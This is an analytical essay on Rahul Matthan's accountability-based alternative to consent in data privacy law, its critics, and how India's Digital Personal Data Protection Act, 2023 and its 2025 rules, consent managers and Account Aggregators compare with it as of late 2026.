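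In *Data and privacy*, Reetika Khera (2026) makes the more basic objection that a regulated market in personal data turns privacy into something people can trade, and she groups Matthan's data rights with proposals for such a market. She gives the example of a food delivery company that sells customers' orders to a health insurer, which uses them to decide whom to cover. The criticism fits Matthan only partly, because his rights are inalienable and he does not propose that people own or sell their data. But under his model the delivery company could still sell the orders freely, and a customer would have a claim only if she could show harm. Matthan also lists the State's sale of data as a question for further work.

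### Can anyone prove harm and enforce the rules?

Pranesh Prakash, then policy director of the Centre for Internet and Society, pointed out in Mint's *Privacy laws* (2017) that someone whose data a company takes without consent does not necessarily have to prove specific harm. Under an accountability model she might have to, and he thought proving it would be "especially impossible given the current state of courts". He also thought companies would lose the certainty consent gives them. Matthan answered the second point by questioning whether anyone benefits from certainty based on uninformed consent.

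Matthan's answer to the first objection has to be inferred from the paper's design. A victim could complain online to the Data Commissioner instead of suing, and the Commissioner could also act on an auditor's report. This would help the rejected applicants in the loan example, who could not tell from a single refusal that the model was biased. But Matthan does not specify whether an auditor's finding would count as proof, or how an applicant would show that an unbiased model would have approved her loan. Without rules on these points, most individuals might be unable to claim even if an audit established that the model discriminated.

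Participants at the roundtable also asked whether a company becomes liable as soon as it identifies someone from scattered data, or only when somebody uses the result against her. Matthan would punish bad security without waiting for harm, but his remedies for processing depend on harm. In *Authorisation and access control architecture as a framework for data and privacy*, the computer scientist Subhashis Banerjee (2018) thought that a law based on detecting infringements was unlikely to work, and wanted systems that control access and check each use in real time. Matthan replies in his March 2018 column that auditors should find problems early. In his paper he is less confident, and concedes that bias can stay hidden for years and that audits mostly correct it afterwards.

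Venkataraman and Patri say that India's existing security audits often added cost and complexity but did little for security, and that new ones might hold back start-ups. The paper would make audits compulsory only above a certain size or where the possible harm is serious. Matthan accepts that small and medium companies would suffer most, but he expects some of the worst leaks to come from them and thinks they should bear the cost. Joint liability could hurt them too, because a large supplier might refuse to deal with a small lender whose mistakes it would have to pay for.

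The auditors would have a great deal of discretion, since Matthan sets no standard for bias. One auditor might check whether the lender approves the same share of applicants from each caste, and another whether it treats equally creditworthy applicants alike. A model could pass one test and fail the other. As a safeguard, Matthan would have the Commissioner review the auditors' judgement from time to time, and published standards would make that review more useful. His comparison with credit ratings is less reassuring because he expects companies to pay for their own audits. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies paid by the issuers of mortgage bonds gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed.

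The accountability model depends on a capable regulator. When Founding Fuel asked whether India had the institutions to enforce it, Matthan replied, "We will have to make it." The doubt remained in August 2026, when Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, described the body set up under the current law as established in law but absent in fact. A weak regulator would damage any privacy law, but Matthan's more than most, because he removes the consent check when data is collected and relies on enforcement afterwards. In a December column that refers back to the book, Matthan (2021) writes that law is not enough and that technology must supplement it.

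Punishing the State is also difficult because a ministry has no turnover on which to base a fine. Participants at the roundtable suggested fining the responsible department a percentage of its budget. That would give officials a reason to take care, but the money would come from public services.

### Related proposals

Matthan told Founding Fuel, "This is not a model I invented," and pointed to the GDPR's accountability provision. That provision requires a controller to follow the regulation's principles and be able to show that it does. According to Mint, the controller must also assess the risks its processing poses to individuals and decide how to address them. The GDPR already lets victims recover their whole loss from any one of the controllers responsible. But they can claim only if someone has broken the regulation, whereas Matthan would compensate people for harm even when the controller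 had followed every procedure. The GDPR also keeps consent as one of several legal grounds for using data.

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone is closer to Matthan, arguing in his book *The Privacy Fallacy* that companies should be held accountable for the consequences of their data practices, "not the practices themselves". *Privacy as Corporate Accountability* (Cofone, 2023) would base this liability on a statute or on tort law, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongs outside a contract. Compensation would depend on the victim's loss, regardless of how badly the company had behaved or what it had foreseen. In the loan example, this principle suggests liability for the full 200 crore, which Matthan's cap would prevent. In *Homo Privaticus*, published in Mint, Matthan welcomes the approach and suggests that India could use tort law to supplement its consent-based statute.

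Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, also wants governments to regulate data companies more like food and drug companies. According to Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026), he supports both liability for harmful algorithms and strict limits on how much data companies collect. Matthan disagrees about the limits, arguing in a May 2025 column for his newsletter, Ex Machina, that the principle of collecting as little data as possible is fast losing its relevance. If harm is hard to prove, Solove's combination is safer because the limits leave companies with less data to misuse.

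Bougiakiotis's *The Case for Control Without Consent in Data Privacy Law* (2024) gives a different reason for abolishing consent. Even people who fully understood every notice would make decisions that are bad for society, because sharing one's own data exposes others, and each person gains by relying on everyone else to be careful. Bougiakiotis would therefore abolish consent but let people keep control through data privacy rights, which is close to Matthan's position in 2017. The argument also answers the charge of paternalism, because a person who agrees to share data about her friends is deciding for them too.

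## What Indian law and data systems did after 2018

India enacted its data protection law in August 2023, five years after *Privacy 3.0* came out, but most of it takes effect only in May 2027. Lawmakers kept the consent model. Two earlier bills would have let people claim compensation for harm, which was closer to what Matthan wanted, but the final law left out that right.

### Why the Srikrishna Committee kept consent

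In July 2017 the government asked a Committee of Experts under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, to propose a law. The committee published a white paper for public comment. One chapter dealt with uninformed consent, consent fatigue and people's lack of bargaining power, and another with the complexity of notices. In its final report, in 2018, the committee wrote more bluntly that "on the internet today, consent does not work". Anirudh Burman quotes the line in his 2020 paper for Carnegie India.

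The committee kept consent because it thought the problem was how companies asked for it. It called notice and choice the "bulwark" of the digital economy, and thought the act of consenting was philosophically important. It therefore proposed stricter rules requiring consent to be free, informed and specific, and a regulator to enforce them.

Matthan had made many of the same complaints in 2017, but that does not mean the committee took them from him. American researchers had been measuring how long it takes to read privacy policies since 2008. One committee member, Arghya Sengupta, came from the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, whose research director later criticised *Privacy 3.0* for giving up on consent.

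Burman thought the committee's proposal did not follow from the problem it had identified. The committee offered no evidence that stricter consent would work better, and it had itself noted that people already receive more disclosure than they can handle. Asking for consent again for every new purpose would add to that load, and people who trusted the law to protect them might take less care. Matthan would probably agree. But Burman wanted a regulator to ban especially harmful contract terms and otherwise respect any agreement a person had willingly made, with no further limits or liability. That would preserve consent as a defence, which Matthan wants to abolish. Someone hurt by an unforeseen combination of data would have a claim only if the regulator had already banned the term she accepted.

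Civil-society groups wanted more rules on collection. In 2018, volunteers working with the Internet Freedom Foundation published the Indian Privacy Code, a model law that kept consent, limited collection to what a stated purpose requires and added controls on government surveillance. Nobody would have to prove harm to enforce the limits on collection. Burman objected that limits tied to a stated purpose would also prevent useful discoveries, such as a lender learning from unusual data that a person without a credit history is a good risk.

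### From the bills to the Act

The committee attached a draft bill to its report, and the government introduced a revised version in parliament in December 2019. It withdrew that bill in 2022 and wrote a much shorter one, which became *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (the DPDP Act). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology supplied the details in the *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*.

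| | 2018 draft bill | 2019 bill | DPDP Act and 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of consent | Main ground for using data, with exceptions | Same | Main ground, alongside a list of "legitimate uses" |
| Definition of harm | A list, including financial loss and discrimination | A similar list | None |
| Compensation to individuals | Yes, for harm caused by a violation | Same | None |
| Largest penalties | 15 crore rupees or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Same | 250 crore rupees, whatever the turnover |
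| Auditors and public scores | Yearly audits of major controllers, with a "data trust score" | Same | Yearly audits of major controllers, no score |
| Chance to remedy before penalty | No set right, but the regulator could warn first | Same | The regulator may accept a promise to put things right |
| Coverage of the State | Covered; security exemption had to be lawful and proportionate | Covered; government could exempt any agency | Covered; government can exempt security agencies completely |

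The bills resembled the accountability model in several ways. Both treated it as harm when a person lost a service or benefit because of an evaluation of her, and both required controllers to process data fairly. If several controllers had caused the harm together, any one of them could have been made to pay all the compensation. In the earlier loan example, the 10,000 rejected applicants could have argued that biased lending was unfair processing and claimed compensation from the richer supplier. But they would have had to show a violation of the law, which Matthan's model does not require.

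Under the DPDP Act, the same applicants would receive nothing. A controller must ensure that data is accurate and complete if it is likely to use the data to make a decision about someone. If the supplier's records were wrong, the regulator, the Data Protection Board, could fine it up to 50 crore rupees, which would go to the government. If the records were accurate but the lender's model was biased, a breach would be hard to identify because the Act contains no general duty of fairness. The closest it comes to a harm standard is a ban on processing likely to damage a child's well-being.

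The Act also repeals section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which requires companies to compensate people for losses caused by negligent security of sensitive personal data. The older rules continue to apply until the repeal takes effect in May 2027, according to a client update from Trilegal (2025), Matthan's own firm. The right to compensation was narrow, but the new Act does not replace it, and people who file a frivolous complaint risk a fine of up to 10,000 rupees.

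The fixed penalties are also harder on small companies than on large ones. For a company with a turnover of 100,000 crore rupees, the maximum fine of 250 crore is 0.25% of turnover, whereas the 2019 bill would have allowed a fine of 4,000 crore. For the small lender in the example, with a turnover of 50 crore, a 50-crore fine would equal a year's revenue. The Board must consider proportionality and the fine's likely effect on the offender, so it would probably impose a smaller one.

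### Audits, promises and the State

The provision that looks most like Matthan's learned intermediaries applies to controllers the government designates as "significant", based on factors such as the amount and sensitivity of the data they handle. Under the ministry's rules, these controllers must carry out an audit and a data protection impact assessment every twelve months and have the main findings sent to the Board. The independent auditor checks whether the controller complies with the Act, not whether its decisions are biased. The controller chooses its own auditor, and the rules do not require it to publish the results.

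Significant controllers must also check that their software, including algorithms, is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. This check may not cover bias, because the rights in the Act are mainly to see, correct and erase one's data, and to complain. The rule mentions software for hosting, storing and sharing data, among other things, but not software that makes decisions about people. A lender could therefore argue that a model that discriminates by caste passes the check, unless the Board reads the rule broadly.

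Other provisions come closer to what Matthan proposed. A controller must comply with the Act whatever its contracts say, and it is also responsible for companies that process data on its behalf. An insurer's customer cannot sign away her right to complain to the Board. Consent covers only the data that a service needs, so a telemedicine app may not use a patient's contact list even if she agrees. The construction worker who had to give a cab app access to her contacts and microphone would have a good argument under this rule.

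The Board may also accept a voluntary undertaking from a controller, which ends the case on the points it covers. This resembles the chance to remedy harm that one reader's summary attributes to *Privacy 3.0*. But the Act does not require the undertaking to include anything for the victims, and the Board can refuse it.

The DPDP Act differs most from Matthan's proposal in how it treats the State. He would have sent broad investigations to a special court, but the Act lets the government exempt agencies entirely on grounds such as security and public order. Public bodies also need no fresh consent to reuse certain records when they provide benefits. In one of the Act's illustrations, a pregnant woman signs up for maternity benefits and the government then uses her data to decide whether she qualifies for others. This may help her, but it also links government records in the way Matthan feared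 Aadhaar would.

A ministry that broke the rules could in principle face a fine, but it would pay the money into the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's main account, from which ministries draw their budgets. The penalty would therefore do little beyond embarrassing the officials responsible.

### The position in December 2026

The law is coming into force in three stages. The provisions that set up the Board took effect on 13 November 2025, and registration of consent managers opened a year later. The duties to give notice and obtain consent start on 13 May 2027, along with people's rights and nearly all the Board's powers to investigate and punish.

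The Board is not deciding cases. The ministry advertised for a chairperson and four members in May 2026 but had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Chaudhary notes that courts had already begun referring litigants to the Board by August. Constitutional challenges are pending before the Supreme Court, so parts of the framework could still change, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva.

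Companies incorporated in India with a net worth of at least 2 crore rupees can apply to become consent managers through a website launched in November. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that the Board will assess the applications and publish a list of those it registers. The Board had no members in mid-November, so nobody could make those decisions. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, points out that people will not be able to use a consent manager with companies until May 2027 anyway.

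One part of the law already in force affects how people hold the State to account. It amended India's freedom of information statute to let officials refuse requests for any personal information. The old clause required them to weigh the public interest in disclosure. PIB's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), a government briefing, correctly notes that another clause still allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm. But an applicant who wants to know which official approved a payment now starts from a weaker position.

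### How electronic consent works

India had meanwhile built a system that gives consent a technical form. Account Aggregators are companies licensed by the central bank to pass financial data between institutions. Suppose a shopkeeper wants a loan and the lender wants to see her bank statements:

1. She registers with an Account Aggregator, usually through an app, and links her bank account.
2. The lender sends a request through the aggregator. It states which data the lender wants, for what purpose, for what period and how long it will keep the data.
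3. She approves or refuses. If she approves, the aggregator creates a digitally signed record of her consent.
4. Her bank checks the record, encrypts the statements and sends them through the aggregator, which cannot read them.
5. The lender decrypts the statements and decides on the loan. She can later withdraw her consent, which stops further transfers.

Before this system existed, she might have handed over paper statements or even her banking password. The electronic system is safer, and the bank sends only the data named in the request.

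Consent managers would extend the idea beyond finance. Under the ministry's rules, they too may not read the data they pass on, and must keep a record of every consent for at least seven years. They owe their duties to the individual and must avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want her data, whereas the tools that collect cookie choices on European websites work for the website. *India's Consent Manager Framework*, published by Privacy Laws & Business, calls the arrangement "genuinely novel".

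Matthan supports this approach. In his next book, *The Third Way* (2023), he argues that India has found an alternative to relying on markets or regulation alone by building legal principles into shared digital systems. This is a change of emphasis from *Privacy 3.0*, because Account Aggregators depend on consent, which he had said no longer protects people.

### Does it answer his objections?

Of the problems with consent, electronic consent best addresses unreadable terms. A request for twelve months of statements for one loan is far easier to understand than a privacy policy. But people could receive a great many requests. ELP's *Consent Manager under the DPDP Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, presents consent managers as the Act's response to consent fatigue, but the framework it describes expects each person to maintain a detailed consent relationship with every company that holds her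 data. A single dashboard makes these consents tidier to manage but does not reduce the number of decisions.

It does little for people who cannot refuse. If every lender asks for bank statements, the shopkeeper can decline only by going without a loan. She may have more control over which months she shares, but the lender decides what is enough.

Unforeseen uses of data are harder to prevent. According to the summary of a November 2024 column in Ex Machina, Matthan thinks the Account Aggregator system has put most data protection principles into code, with the exception of use limitation. The software can control what leaves the bank, but not what the lender does with the statements after decrypting them. He discusses a possible solution that would split the data among several computers, which would work out an answer jointly without any of them seeing the whole. The lender would learn whether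 the applicant meets its criteria but would never hold her statements. Until something like this is in use, the limit depends on law and on people finding out about violations.

Sensitive facts can also still be inferred from other data. A bank statement can reveal a person's religion through donations or an illness through pharmacy bills. Another gap is that the DPDP Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. A company that inferred a blogger's health from her posts could claim this exception, and she could reply that she never published her diagnosis. The Data Protection Board has not yet decided the question.

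Electronic consent may strengthen the defence that Matthan wanted to remove. Under the Act, a controller that relies on consent must prove that it gave notice and that the person agreed. A signed record kept for seven years is strong proof. It protects people from companies that falsely claim consent, but it also helps a company defend itself when a customer agreed to something she could not assess.

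### Matthan's position since the Act

Matthan restates his 2017 proposal in *Homo Privaticus*, which Mint published in October 2024. He compares the person imagined by privacy law with the perfectly rational person of economic theory and argues that neither exists, partly because companies design consent requests to trick people into agreeing. He concedes that India may seem "already too committed" to consent, but hopes that tort law and the Board's interpretation of the Act can help.

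The Act makes both hopes hard to fulfil. The Board can issue directions and send the parties to mediation, but no provision lets it award damages. Civil courts may not hear any matter that falls within the Board's powers. A victim suing for damages could argue that this bar doesn't cover her claim, because the Board cannot award damages and the Act, by its own terms, adds to other laws. Judges have yet to decide whether that argument succeeds, and she would still have to prove a wrong that Indian tort law recognises.

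His other columns show more interest in making data useful. According to its summary in Ex Machina, a September 2024 column welcomes a new public system for sharing non-financial data because it will give lenders more ways to judge borrowers. In 2017 he had warned about lenders who judged people by their phone bills. The two positions are compatible if lenders answer for unfair decisions, but the Act does not make them do so. In 2025, according to Ex Machina, he wrote that the new rules had clarified the role of consent managers. His column "Big Data Protection" argues against the principle of collecting as little data as possible, which it traces to the 1970s. Another column that spring, "Bias is Good", describes bias as a useful shortcut for sorting information. If so, the auditors in his model would need a way to tell useful bias from unfair bias, which he had not supplied in 2017.

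In his 2023 podcast interview, Matthan said companies should need permission to collect data and remain liable afterwards. India has adopted the consent half of that position. Lawmakers refused to adopt the liability half, and India's experience doesn't show whether it would work, because the country has never made controllers generally liable for harm. The new consent duties have not started either. The clearest lesson so far concerns enforcement, since the Board had no members more than three years after parliament passed the Act. Matthan's Data Commissioner would have needed the same kind of appointments before anyone could receive compensation.
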